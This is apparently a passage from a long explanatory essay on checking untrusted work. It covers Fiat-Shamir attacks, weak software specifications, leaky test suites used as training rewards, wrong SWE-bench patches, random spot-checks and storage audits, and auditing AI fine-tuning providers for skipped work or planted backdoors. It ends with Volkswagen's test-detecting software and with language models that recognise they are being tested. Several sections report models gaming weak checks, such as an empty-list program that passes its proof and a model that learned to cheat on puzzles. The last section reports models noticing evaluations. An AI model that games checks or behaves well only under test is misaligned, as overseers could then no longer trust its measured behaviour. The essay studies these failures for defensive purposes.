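All of these protocols need a checker who is present to toss coins. That is awkward when thousands of computers have to check the same proof, as on a blockchain. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed a way around this, now called the Fiat-Shamir transformation. The prover computes each challenge by applying a public hash function, which scrambles its input so that the output looks random, to everything sent so far. The prover can then write out the whole exchange as one document, and anyone can recompute the challenges.

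This preserves a form of "commit, then challenge", because changing an earlier message changes the challenge. But the adversary can now test false answers in private before submitting one. If a hash function chose the 20 vectors in Freivalds's check, the adversary could keep changing the false entry and recomputing the vectors until they missed it. That takes about a million attempts, which a laptop can make in seconds. A soundness error of one in a million is therefore far too high here, although it is low enough for a live exchange.

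The hash must also cover everything the adversary could still change. If it covered A and B but not C, the adversary would know the vectors before choosing C. Some real systems have had this flaw because they left the statement itself out of the hash. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) cites several attacks that followed.

The usual argument that the transformation is safe treats the hash function as a huge table of random values that anyone can consult but no short program can reproduce. Cryptographers call this the random oracle model. Real hash functions are short programs, so proofs in the model don't strictly apply to them. The blog post *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025) calls such models "bogus" and warns that they sometimes inspire confidence in totally insecure schemes. Starting in the early 2000s, researchers built protocols that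 were secure in the model but insecure with every real hash function. They had designed those protocols to fail, so most cryptographers didn't expect the problem to affect systems in use.

Khovratovich and colleagues demonstrated an attack on a popular kind of proof system built on GKR, a protocol that uses sum-check to verify computations. The prover claims that a certain circuit, a fixed network of additions and multiplications, outputs y for some input w. The prover sends y and a commitment to w, a short string that makes it infeasible to switch to another input later. The checker then treats the claimed and true outputs as polynomials and compares their values at a random point r. Under Fiat-Shamir, r is the hash of the circuit's fingerprint, the claimed output and the commitment.

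The attack works because the prover may choose the circuit, and a circuit can compute the hash function. The adversary builds a circuit that computes the challenge r and outputs the pair (r, r − 1), then claims that the output is (0, 0). The claim is false because r and r − 1 can't both be zero. The line with value r at 0 and r − 1 at 1 is r − X, which is zero only at X = r, the point where the checker evaluates it. If the hash is 37, for example, the true output is (37, 36) and its line is 37 − X, which is zero at 37. The line for the claimed output is zero everywhere, so the two agree at 37, and the adversary completes the rest of the proof honestly. As in the sum-check example, knowing the challenge lets the adversary turn a false claim into a true one.

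The value of r depends on the circuit's fingerprint, and writing the fingerprint into the circuit would change the fingerprint. The adversary therefore supplies the fingerprint as the input w.

The attack works for any hash function, provided the proof system allows circuits deep enough to compute both the hash and the commitment. Khovratovich and colleagues also show how to rewrite almost any circuit so that it computes the same function but lets the adversary "prove" any output for a chosen input. Whether a proof can be trusted then depends on how the circuit is written, which is much harder to inspect than what it computes.

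Opinions differ on how much this matters in practice. An entry on Bruce Schneier's blog, *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, calls the result exciting in theory but predicts no real-world attacks because the situations are still "highly contrived". The circuit is contrived, but the proof system is not, and the company Polyhedra changed its Expander software after the researchers reported the attack. The researchers add that circuits containing hash functions are common in practice, because developers use them to prove that another proof is valid. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extends the attack to systems in which a program generates the statement to be proved, including variants of two well-known proof systems, Spartan and Aurora.

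Khovratovich and colleagues suggest allowing only circuits too shallow to compute the hash function, but they don't know whether this is enough. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, consider this restriction highly impractical, because real hash functions are simple and the computations people want to verify are large. They propose making the challenge harder to compute. The prover must first solve a puzzle derived from the messages so far and include the solution in the hash input. Solving the puzzle takes more work than the circuit can do, but the checker can verify the solution quickly. Their security proof also uses an idealised model, though one in which circuits can query the hash function. Fenzi's simpler remedy for generated statements is to derive the first challenge from the finished statement instead of the program that generates it.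 The transformed system is then provably as sound as it would be without the generating step.

The interactive version of the GKR system, in which the checker draws r itself after receiving the commitment, remains sound. However, people who weren't there must trust that the checker drew r at random and only after the commitment arrived.

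## What software tests accept by mistake

The checks in the previous section test exactly what the user wants to know, such as whether one matrix is the product of two others. Few programs come with a condition this exact, so someone has to write one, and an adversary who reads it can look for outputs that meet it without doing what the user wants.

Let R(x, y) mean that the owner would want output y for input x, and let C(x, y) mean that the checker accepts y for x. The specification gap is the difference between C and R, and an adversary looks for cases where C is true and R is false. Suppose a program f satisfies C on every input but R on hardly any. Then V(f, k) = accept for every key k, and the soundness error is 1. Hiding the test inputs or drawing a million of them doesn't help, because f satisfies C on all of them.

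A proof checker can accept a wrong program if the formal condition is too weak, even though the proof covers every possible input. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) collects tasks in which a language model must write a program and prove that it meets a formal condition. One task was to sort a list and remove duplicates. The condition required the output to be in order, and a number to be in the output exactly when it was in the input and occurred once in the output. The model wrote a program that always returns the empty list, and the proof checker accepted it. The empty list meets the condition because no number is in it and no number occurs once in it, so both sides of "exactly when" are false for every number. The condition allows any selection of the input's distinct numbers in order, so for the input [5, 3, 5] a program may return [3, 5], [3] or [].

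### Stored answers and reference programs

The simplest way to judge an output is to compare it with a right answer stored beforehand. Hughes's slides in *How to Specify it!* give the example of testing that a list-reversing routine turns 1, 2, 3 into 3, 2, 1. If the stored answer is right, the test accepts no wrong output for that input. Stored answers are sometimes wrong, however. Gupta and Joshi report that wrong references affect 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems. Even when the stored answers are right, an adversary who has read the test needs to be right only on the stored inputs, as the contractor with the lookup table was. This method can't check fresh random inputs, because they have no stored answers.

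A reference implementation is a second program for the same task, and it can supply the expected output for any input. Hughes objects that for list reversal the second program is no easier to write than the first, and that its author will probably make the same mistakes. The method makes more sense when the owner already has a correct program that is too slow, or is replacing an old one.

An adversary who knows the checking method can get any program accepted that agrees with the reference, including its errors. Suppose the reference counts every fourth year as a leap year. A program with the same rule is wrong about 2100 but passes on every year the checker could draw, while a correct program fails if the checker draws 2100. If the reference has no errors, a wrong program must disagree with it on some inputs, and it passes only if the checker doesn't draw them. The comparison must also allow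 for tasks with several right answers. If two routes are equally short, a checker that accepts only the reference's route will reject a correct program that returns the other one.

### Properties

The owner can avoid needing an expected output by stating properties that every right output must have. Claessen and Hughes (2000), in *QuickCheck*, describe the tool that made this style of testing popular. The programmer writes a property as a short function, and QuickCheck tries it on 100 random inputs. They give three laws for reversing lists:

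- Reversing a list with one element leaves it unchanged.
- Reversing two lists joined together gives the reverse of the second followed by the reverse of the first.
- Reversing a list twice gives back the original.

A routine that obeys both the one-element law and the joining law on every list must reverse every list. Any list can be split into single elements. The one-element law determines what those elements are in the output, and the joining law determines their order.

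If the owner leaves out either the joining law or the one-element law, a wrong routine passes on every input, even if the owner also tests the law about reversing twice. Without the joining law, the adversary can return the list unchanged, which satisfies both remaining laws. Without the one-element law, the adversary can reverse the list and change the sign of every number, so that 1, 2, 3 becomes −3, −2, −1. This routine satisfies the joining law, and applying it twice restores the original list.

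For a harder task, it is hard to tell whether a set of properties is complete. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) has language models turn informal programming problems into formal conditions. One problem required pairs of numbers with no common factor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a condition requiring only that the numbers not both be even, which accepts 3 and 6. On another problem, the same model required the program to output a valid rectangle but omitted the requirement that it be the best one. Models also made the opposite mistake, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote an elaborate condition that rejected correct solutions.

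*Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) found overly strict properties too. Of 15 sets of generated properties, two rejected a trusted program, both because they required a Roman numeral converter to report an error for "IIII". False alarms waste developers' time, so bug-finding tools often use cautious properties. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) reproduces the instructions for one such tool, Agentic-PBT. They tell the model to test only inputs that the code expects, even if this leaves some valid inputs untested. That is sensible when the programmer is honest, but an adversary who reads the tests will make the program fail on the inputs they leave out.

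The random generator can also leave inputs out. In the simplest version that Claessen and Hughes give, random whole numbers run from −20 to 20. A contractor who has read this can deliver a routine that fails on any list containing 21, and no test from that generator will reveal it. A generator can also unintentionally favor some inputs. To test a routine that inserts a number into an ordered list, Claessen and Hughes generated random lists and discarded those that weren't in order. Long random lists are seldom in order, so in one run of 100 tests, 81 used a list with at most one element and none used a list longer than five. They recommend generating ordered lists directly. The property they tested also requires only that the result be in order, so a routine that throws the new number away passes on every list.

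An owner can look for gaps in the condition by testing it on outputs known to be wrong. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) did something similar for 110 programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote one condition that was too weak, one that was too strong and one that was right. The proof checker accepted the program with all three, but ordinary test cases exposed the two bad ones.

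### Relations between runs

Metamorphic testing checks whether two outputs are related as they should be, which helps when nobody can judge either output alone. Suppose a program computes sines, and there is no other source for the sine of 1.234. Since sin(x) = sin(π − x), the checker can run the program on 1.234 and on π − 1.234 (about 1.9076) and compare the results. A correct program returns about 0.9438 both times. If the results differ by more than rounding error, at least one is wrong.

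A program that returns 7 for every input also passes, whatever x the checker draws. So does one that returns (x − π/2)², or any other function whose graph is symmetrical about x = π/2. The owner could add a second relation, sin(−x) = −sin(x), which excludes both programs. But a program that always returns 0 satisfies both relations, and so do 2 sin(x) and sin(3x).

Other conditions do determine the sine function completely. One such pair is

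sin(3x) = 3 sin(x) − 4 sin³(x) and |sin(x) − x| ≤ |x|³/6.

For a very small x, the inequality fixes the output almost exactly. The equation then fixes it at 3x, 9x, 27x and so on, up to an input of any size. A small enough starting x makes the remaining error as small as desired, so in exact arithmetic only the sine function satisfies both conditions everywhere. An owner who checks relations therefore has to work out which functions satisfy them, because running more inputs doesn't show this.

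*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed the method for finding honest mistakes. One of its examples is a faulty routine that looks up numbers in the ordered list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. Given 25, it correctly returns position 6. The tester then looks up the numbers on either side, 18 and 40, which should be at positions 5 and 7. The routine reports both as missing because one of its steps skips an element.

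Chen and colleagues also consider a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network of two-way roads. Confirming that a long route is the shortest is hard, but the distance should be the same in the opposite direction. The shortest distances to and from any point on the route should also add up to the total. The researchers expect these relations to expose a faulty program because it will most likely make a different mistake on the second run.

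An adversary can pass consistency checks by making the same mistake every time. Suppose a program ignores the shortest road in the network whenever the remaining roads still connect every point, but is otherwise correct. Its distances are the same in both directions and add up along each route, because they are the true distances in the network without that road. Every road on its routes also exists. The program therefore passes all these checks on every network, but its answer is wrong whenever every shortest route uses the ignored road.

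### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing estimates how many faults a test suite would miss. The tester makes many copies of a correct program, each with one small change, such as a plus sign replaced by a minus sign. These copies are called mutants, and a mutant is killed if it fails a test. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, not counting mutants that behave exactly like the original program.

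Suppose a program returns the larger of two numbers by returning a if a > b and b otherwise. Its suite has two tests, that 3 and 1 give 3, and that 2 and 5 give 5. Replacing > with < or always returning b makes the first test fail, and always returning a makes the second fail. Replacing > with ≥ doesn't change the output, because when the numbers are equal it doesn't matter which one the program returns. The suite detects all three changes that affect the output, so its mutation score is 100%. But a program that is right for numbers up to 100 and returns 0 for anything larger also passes both tests.

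People usually justify mutation testing by arguing that programmers write nearly correct code, so small changes resemble their mistakes. The mutation score is therefore an average over a particular collection of faults, whereas an adversary picks a fault because the suite misses it. Even a score of 99% doesn't limit how often the suite accepts that fault. A low score is more informative, since each surviving mutant that behaves differently from the original program is a wrong program that the suite accepts and an adversary could submit.

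### Wrong patches on SWE-bench

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used mutants designed to survive the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects. An AI agent submits a patch for each issue, and the checker runs the project's own tests, including those its developers wrote alongside their fix. The developers wanted to check one particular fix, so they had little reason to write tests that reject every wrong one.

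SWE-ABS uses a language model (GPT-5 in the main experiment) to add tests in two stages. In the first stage, the model uses the issue, the developers' fix and the original tests to write more tests. It then loosens any tests that depend on incidental details of the fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. A separate analysis finds the lines of code that affect the fix or depend on it, and the model writes tests for any of these lines that no test has run.

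A test can run a faulty line without detecting the fault, so in the second stage the model writes wrong patches that pass the existing tests. A majority vote of three model judgements decides whether each patch is relevant and behaves differently from the developers' fix. For each wrong patch that still passes, the model writes a test to reject it. If a patch is equivalent to the fix but fails, the model relaxes the test responsible.

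Yu and colleagues then ran the new tests on 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard, all of which had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%, including at least one patch on 251 of the 500 issues (50.2%). The leading agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. The extra tests from the start of the first stage caught patches on 190 issues. Adding tests for the unused lines raised this only to 198, and adding tests for the surviving mutants raised it to 251.

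Many of the faults were ordinary oversights. In one issue, a database password had to go into an environment variable, which must be text. The developers' fix converted the password to text, but their test used only a password that was already text. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion and still passed. In a hand-checked sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed only part of the problem.

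The new tests for 53 issues were too strict because they required details that only the developers' fix had, such as output no longer than 42 characters. Yu and colleagues found these tests by inspecting all 500 issues and corrected them by hand. With those 53 issues excluded, the tests still reject 1,683 patches, about 15% of the total. The overall finding therefore holds without the corrections, provided the inspection found most of the bad tests.

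The agents in these tests were trying to fix the issues, so the 19.78% is an average over honest mistakes and doesn't measure what an adversary could do. Gupta and Joshi report a separate audit that did use an attacker. For 18.4% of the sampled SWE-bench Verified issues, the attacker's first attempt produced a patch that passed despite being known to be wrong. The share rose to 28.5% when the attacker could keep trying. Both figures are shares of issues rather than patches, so they aren't comparable with the 19.78%. They are also minimums, since a better attacker might succeed on more issues.

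The soundness error of the strengthened tests is also unknown. An adversary can attack the new tests by repeating the procedure for writing surviving mutants. Yu and colleagues published those tests, so an adversary who knows the scheme also knows all the test instances.

### Training on a leaky test suite

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tested whether training a model on tests that accept so many wrong programs makes it worse. The experiment was preregistered, so the main measurements and the thresholds for judging them were fixed before the data existed. It trained copies of a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) on 250 short Python problems from the MBPP collection. One group of copies earned rewards for passing the original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 tests per problem. Everything else was the same, and each group had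 five training runs of 400 steps.

The copies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward. On problems that neither group had seen, graded with the larger test set, they scored only 0.20 points lower. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin the study had set in advance. The leaky tests had inflated the reward without measurably reducing the copies' ability.

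An audit of all 2,821 apparent false acceptances, cases in which a rewarded program failed the larger test set, confirmed faulty code in 47.57%. The rest had other causes, including errors in the additional tests and inputs that the problem statement didn't allow.

Wrong programs didn't take a growing share of the rewards as training went on. Among the problems that kept producing them, the largest source yielded 55 confirmed wrong programs, all different, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of errors. This is partly because the training method gives the same reward to every accepted answer within a group of answers to the same problem, so it favours wrong answers only when no right answer in the group is accepted. In about 12% of the groups with an accepted answer, every accepted answer failed the larger test set, so there was some pressure towards errors. Runs of 800 steps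 with two other small models showed no growth either, although for one of them the experiment could easily have missed a modest rise.

In the train puzzles of Helff and colleagues, by contrast, the model did learn to cheat. A likely reason is that the same cheat, listing the eastbound trains, worked on every puzzle, while the tests for each MBPP problem had a different flaw that the model would have had to find separately. The study's conclusions don't cover larger models or longer training.

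It also found a way to locate weak tests with little compute. Before training, it drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. These counts predicted which problems would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the problems flagged as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the larger set, compared with 2.1% on the others. The prediction works because the trained model keeps making the untrained model's mistakes. It does not apply to an adversary who has read the tests and can store the three expected answers for every problem, including those the audit found clean.

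## Hidden tests as a random sample

Stored answers help an adversary much less when the owner draws tests at random from a large body of finished work and can soundly check any single item. Suppose a hospital pays a contractor to type up 10,000 handwritten records. The hospital can compare a typed record with the original, but comparing all of them would cost nearly as much as typing them. The contractor delivers all 10,000 records, 100 of them invented. The hospital then picks some at random to compare with the originals.

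Let N be the number of items, t the number that the adversary has corrupted, and c the number that the owner checks. The first check misses the corruption with probability (N − t)/N. That leaves N − 1 items, of which N − t − 1 are good, so the second check misses with probability (N − t − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying the c fractions gives the adversary's chance of escaping. The owner's chance of finding at least one corrupted item is therefore

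P = 1 − C(N − t, c) / C(N, c),

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c items from n. None of the fractions is larger than the first, so

P ≥ 1 − (1 − t/N)ᶜ.

This simpler formula depends on the share of items corrupted, not on the total number of items. If the adversary has corrupted 1% of the items, the exact chances of detection are as follows.

| Items in total | 300 checks | 460 checks |
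|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | 95.3% | 99.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 95.1% | 99.0% |

The simpler formula gives 95.1% and 99.0% regardless of the total number of records, so 300 comparisons would work almost as well if the hospital had ten million records.

In *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts*, Tadi, Gopalachari and colleagues (2026) compared the exact formula with results from a storage service they simulated on one machine. They altered 10 of 1,000 stored objects and drew thousands of random samples. Samples of 100 objects caught the alteration 65.1% of the time, close to the 65.3% calculated from the formula. Checking 100 objects took about 150 milliseconds whether the store held 1,000 objects or 10,000, while checking all 10,000 took 14.3 seconds.

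Sampling is much worse at finding small corruptions. If the contractor invents only one record, the chance of finding it is c/N, so checking 460 of 10,000 records finds it 4.6% of the time. The adversary chooses how many records to corrupt and has no reason to corrupt more than one if one is enough.

### A sample with no failures

An owner usually doesn't know t and has only a sample with no failures. By the rule of three, if c random checks find no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/c with 95% confidence.

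To derive the rule, let p be the failure rate at which a sample of c checks would come out clean only one time in twenty, so that (1 − p)ᶜ = 0.05. For small p, the left side is close to e⁻ᵖᶜ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so p is about 3/c. Three hundred clean checks give an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The 95% describes the procedure, not any particular submission. A submission with a failure rate of 1% or more passes 300 checks at most 5% of the time. If the owner counts only such submissions as wrong, the soundness error is at most 5%. The contractor's sorting routine in the first section faced only 100 random lists, so with the same tolerance its checker has a soundness error of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million clean tests.

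### Sentinels in a stored file

Cryptographers have used random sampling to check companies that store other people's files, since such a company can profit by cheating. *Cloud Data Auditing Using Proofs of Retrievability* (Sengupta and Ruj, 2017) describes a hypothetical server with 100 gigabytes of space that promises 100 gigabytes to each of two clients and keeps half of each client's data. Checking ten random blocks would expose this 99.9% of the time, but the client has often deleted its own copy and has nothing to compare the blocks with.

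In 2007 Juels and Kaliski, in *PORs*, proposed a solution they called a proof of retrievability. It hides test blocks, called sentinels, among the file's own data. Before uploading the file, the owner prepares it in four steps:

1. It splits the file into blocks of 128 bits and adds redundant blocks using an error-correcting code, which can rebuild the original if some blocks are wrong.
2. It encrypts every block.
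3. It generates the sentinels, random-looking blocks of the same length, from a secret key and a counter, and adds them to the file.
4. It shuffles all the blocks into an order that also depends on the key.

The owner can then delete its copy, keeping only the key and a count of the sentinels it has used. To run a check, it works out the positions of the next batch of sentinels and asks the server for those blocks. It then regenerates the sentinels from the key and compares them with the blocks the server returned.

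The sentinels are unrelated to the file's contents. If the server could find them, it could keep them, throw the file away and pass every check. In an unencrypted text file, finding them would be easy, because they would be the blocks of gibberish. Encryption makes the file's other blocks look like gibberish too, and with a good cipher the server cannot feasibly tell them from the sentinels. A server that deletes 20% of the blocks will therefore lose about 20% of the sentinels, so each sentinel the owner requests has about a one in five chance of exposing the deletion.

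This still misses small losses, and a small loss can ruin a file. Sengupta and Ruj give the example of a compressed file that loses its compression table. The owner therefore chooses an error-correcting code strong enough to repair any loss that the sentinels would probably miss. A server then has to do a lot of damage to destroy the file, and that much damage is easy to detect.

Juels and Kaliski work through an example with a two-gigabyte file, which has about 134 million blocks. The code adds 32 blocks to every 223 and can repair up to 16 wrong blocks in each resulting chunk of 255. With a million sentinels as well, the stored file is about 15% larger than the original.

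Suppose the server corrupts 0.5% of the blocks, or about 770,000. The shuffle scatters the damage, so the average chunk has fewer than 1.3 wrong blocks, and the chance that any chunk has too many to repair is less than 1 in 200,000. A check of 1,000 sentinels catches this server at least 71% of the time, and its chance of passing twelve such checks is less than one in a million. The 71% figure allows for a server that still returns many of the damaged blocks correctly some of the time. A server that had deleted them would fail a single check 99.3% of the time.

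The order of the blocks must stay secret too, because a server that knew which 255 blocks made up a chunk could destroy that chunk, and part of the file with it, without touching a sentinel.

Each sentinel works only once, because a request reveals its position and the server could then keep that block and delete others. A million sentinels last for 1,000 checks, or nearly three years at one check a day. If the owner replaces a few blocks of the file, the server also learns that those blocks aren't sentinels and can delete them with little risk.

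Passing a check doesn't guarantee that the server will return the file. A retrieval asks for every block, so the server can recognise it and refuse, even if it has answered every check honestly. Juels and Kaliski assume a server with no memory, whose answer to a request doesn't depend on earlier requests. They argue that any useful definition needs some restriction of this kind.

### Making every block a test

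In the same year, *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) proposed a scheme with no special test blocks. The owner uses a secret key to compute a short tag for each block and stores the tags on the server with the file. To run a check, the owner names a random set of blocks and asks the server to prove that it still has them. Because the owner may ask about any block, the server has no test blocks to look for, and the owner can run as many checks as it likes.

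Sending all the requested blocks would take time, so the server combines them into one short proof. In a toy version, the key is 7, and each block's tag is 7 times the block plus a secret number for its position, modulo 101. Two blocks, 20 and 5, have secret numbers 3 and 8, so their tags are 42 and 43. When the owner asks about both, the server returns the sum of the blocks, 25, and the sum of the tags, 85. The owner computes 7 × 25 + 3 + 8 = 186, which is 85 modulo 101, and accepts. If the server has lost the second block and guesses 6, it returns 26 as the sum of the blocks. The owner then expects the tags to add up to 92, which the server can't work out without the key.

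The real tags use modular exponentiation on very large numbers. The journal version, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, reports that the request and the proof are each slightly more than a kilobit. In its example, 1% of a file's 10,000 blocks are corrupted, and checking 460 random blocks gives a better than 99% chance of detection, as in the table above. In a test on a 64-megabyte file, sampling reduced the checking time from 1.8 seconds to 0.4.

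Possession checks alone also miss small losses. Ateniese and colleagues point out that a company might hide a minor accident to protect its reputation, even if it would never delete files to save money. The journal version therefore adds an error-correcting code, which for reasonable settings reduces the chance of failure from about one in a hundred to one in ten billion. Juels and Kaliski describe a similar variant of their own protocol that replaces the sentinels with a tag on every group of five blocks. In their example, this makes the stored file 16.5% larger than the original instead of 15%, but the owner never runs out of checks. The variant keeps the encryption and the shuffle because without them the server could still destroy a single chunk.

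### Ringers and cut-and-choose

Sampling can also check a computation that the owner hasn't done. Golle and Mironov (2001), in *Uncheatable Distributed Computations*, considered projects that divide a huge computation among strangers' computers and pay for the work. Suppose such a project is looking for the input that produces a target value under a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Each participant has a million inputs to try. Almost no participant will find the target, so one who does nothing and reports failure is nearly always right.

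The owner can catch such cheats with ringers. It secretly picks, say, ten of the participant's million inputs, computes their outputs (the ringers), and adds these to the list of values to look for. An honest participant finds all ten matching inputs, while one who stops halfway has only about a one in a thousand chance of doing so.

The participant can't find the ringers' inputs by reversing the function, and can't tell the ringers from the real target. The owner must also hide how many ringers there are, for instance by adding decoy values that no input in the range produces. Otherwise a participant could stop after finding the last one. The owner can make ten ringers with only ten evaluations of the function, but they do little to stop a participant from skipping a small part of the range. A participant who skips a tenth of it still finds all ten ringers 35% of the time.

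Cut-and-choose is named after the way two children share a cake, where one cuts and the other chooses. Cryptographers use it in secure computation, which lets two parties compute a result from their private data without showing it to each other. In a common method, the first party encrypts a circuit for the calculation and the second runs it. The second party can't see what the encrypted circuit does, so the first could send one that computes something else.

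To prevent this, the first party sends s separately encrypted copies of the circuit. The second party picks some at random, and the first must reveal the secrets that open them for inspection. Inspection makes those copies useless for the real calculation. If all the opened copies are correct, the second party runs the others.

If the second party opens all but one, a cheat who corrupts a single copy succeeds with probability 1/s, so an error of one in a million takes a million copies. It's much better to open half the copies, run the other half and take the majority result. The cheat then has to corrupt at least a quarter of all the copies and hope that the second party opens none of them. When s is a multiple of four, the probability of this is

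C(3s/4, s/2) / C(s, s/2),

which is 1 in 4,588 for 40 copies and about 1 in 800,000 for 64. As s grows, it falls roughly as 2 to the power −0.31s.

More recent protocols let the second party recover the right result if at least one of the copies it runs is good. To succeed, a cheating first party must then corrupt every copy that the second party runs and none that it opens. If the second party tosses a coin for each of the s copies to decide whether to run or open it, the first party must guess every toss, and its chance of success is about 2⁻ˢ.

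### What sampling requires

Besides a sound check for each item, sampling works only under four conditions.

As in the earlier protocols, the commitment must come before the challenge. The adversary must also be unable to change the standard that the owner checks against, so Tadi and colleagues compute a single 32-byte hash from all the stored objects and publish it on a blockchain, where the storage company can't alter it.

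The draw must be unpredictable. Tadi and colleagues mention that the owner can derive it from the hashes of blockchain blocks, so that outsiders can confirm the selection. This is safe if, when the work is fixed, nobody can predict or influence the hash.

The tests must be indistinguishable from the rest of the work, because the formula assumes that the adversary is as likely to corrupt a tested item as any other. If the adversary can recognise the tests and do only those honestly, the owner will detect nothing, however many tests it runs. To prevent this, the owner can either disguise special items as ordinary work, as with sentinels and ringers, or choose ordinary items to test after the work is finished, as in provable data possession and cut-and-choose. Choosing items afterwards is simpler if the owner can check any item. Disguised tests are more useful when the owner can know only a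 few answers.

Finally, the owner must be able to tolerate a loss too small for the sample to detect. An error-correcting code makes this possible for files, and a majority vote does so for encrypted circuits. The hospital has no such remedy, because it can't reconstruct an invented record from the other 9,999. If one false record could list the wrong blood group for a patient, the hospital should check the blood group in every record and use sampling for the less important details.

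### Spot-checking an AI provider

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses sampling to check cloud providers that fine-tune language models, or train existing models further on a client's data. If the model is proprietary, the client never sees its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The provider could skip half the training, plant a backdoor or answer later queries with a cheaper model, and the client might not notice.

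Their system, AFTUNE, divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers of the network for a few consecutive training steps. During training, the provider saves the values at the edges of each block and sends the client their hashes. The client later chooses some blocks to check. For each one, an enclave on the provider's hardware, like the one in Bicakci's grant scheme, compares the saved values with the hashes, repeats the computation and sends the client a verdict without revealing the parameters. One block's output is the next block's input, so the blocks form a continuous record from a base model whose hash the provider has published. AFTUNE checks the model's answers to queries in the same way.

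Keeping these records lengthened the training of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, by 18% to 36%, depending on block size. Repeating one block in the enclave took 21 to 76 seconds. Jin and colleagues calculated the chance of detecting several kinds of cheating.

| What the provider does | What the client checks | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half the training steps | 5% of all blocks | 99.3% |
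| Replaces 10% of the training examples | 20% of all blocks | 35.9% |
| Replaces 10% of the training examples | 10% of the blocks that take in the data | 97.8% |
| Alters 10% of the parameters at one step | 50% of all blocks | 50.0% |

A provider that skips work has to cheat on many blocks to save much money, so a small sample will probably catch it. Sabotage may affect only one block, in which case the chance of detection is the share of blocks the client checks. AFTUNE has no equivalent of an error-correcting code to repair the damage, so a client who fears sabotage would have to check every block. Jin and colleagues argue that even moderate odds of detection are a strong deterrent, because being caught once would permanently destroy trust in the provider. That may hold for a company with many customers, but their threat model also includes an intruder who has taken over the company's systems,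 and the argument is less convincing there.

They advise clients to wait until training has finished before checking anything. If a client starts earlier, the provider can see when the enclave runs and which blocks it loads, and can shift its cheating to blocks the client seems less likely to check.

The enclave has to allow for small discrepancies when it checks each block, because different processors round numbers differently. This could let a provider tamper with the model's answers when the computation uses bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI. In many of the settings Jin and colleagues tested, the rounding errors in bfloat16 were about as large as deliberate changes that would alter the output. With 32-bit numbers, the errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, so harmful changes stood out, and Jin and colleagues recommend at least this precision for checking answers. In training,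 successful tampering with the parameters required changes far larger than the rounding errors, even in bfloat16.

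## Systems that recognise a test or fail only on rare inputs

A system's failure rate on a hidden random sample sometimes reveals very little about how it will behave in later use. The system may recognise tests and behave well only on them, or it may fail on so few inputs that no sample of practical size would include one.

### The Volkswagen emissions test

US regulators measure a car's exhaust on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The car follows a drive cycle, a fixed schedule of speeds that the regulators publish. In a statement of facts agreed with the US Department of Justice in 2017, Volkswagen admitted that it had designed cars to recognise this test.

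In 2006 the company was developing a diesel engine for American cars. Supervisors realised that the engine couldn't meet the stricter limits on nitrogen oxides due in 2007 and still attract enough buyers. Engineers therefore wrote software that recognised the published drive cycles. During a test, the car ran in a mode that met the limits. At other times it cut back its emission controls and sometimes emitted 35 times the limit.

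In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. They changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched only when it recognised a test. To make recognition more reliable, they also had the software monitor the steering wheel, which stays still during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen added this feature to cars already on the road through an update, which it described to regulators and customers as an improvement.

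Keeping the drive cycle secret would probably not have solved the problem, because a test can be unpredictable and still be easy to recognise. Even if the regulators had set a new schedule of speeds for every test, the software could still have used the motionless steering wheel as a sign that the car was on rollers.

The cheating came to light because researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road, in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation. Two of the three vehicles they tested were Volkswagen diesels, which emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Regulators questioned the company for more than a year before an employee, against instructions, revealed in August 2015 that some cars treated their exhaust differently on a dynamometer. By then Volkswagen and its subsidiaries had sold about 585,000 cars with such software in the United States.

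That September the US Environmental Protection Agency told manufacturers that it would add tests designed to find such software, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015). Since 2017 the European Union has also required new types of car to pass a test on public roads, with portable instruments measuring their emissions. On these roads, traffic, hills and weather vary from trip to trip, and the driver has to steer.

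### Language models that recognise tests

A language model can also recognise a test from its setting. The company in the scenario may be obviously invented, or the request may be one that no real user would make. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that the share of cases in which a model's written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run.

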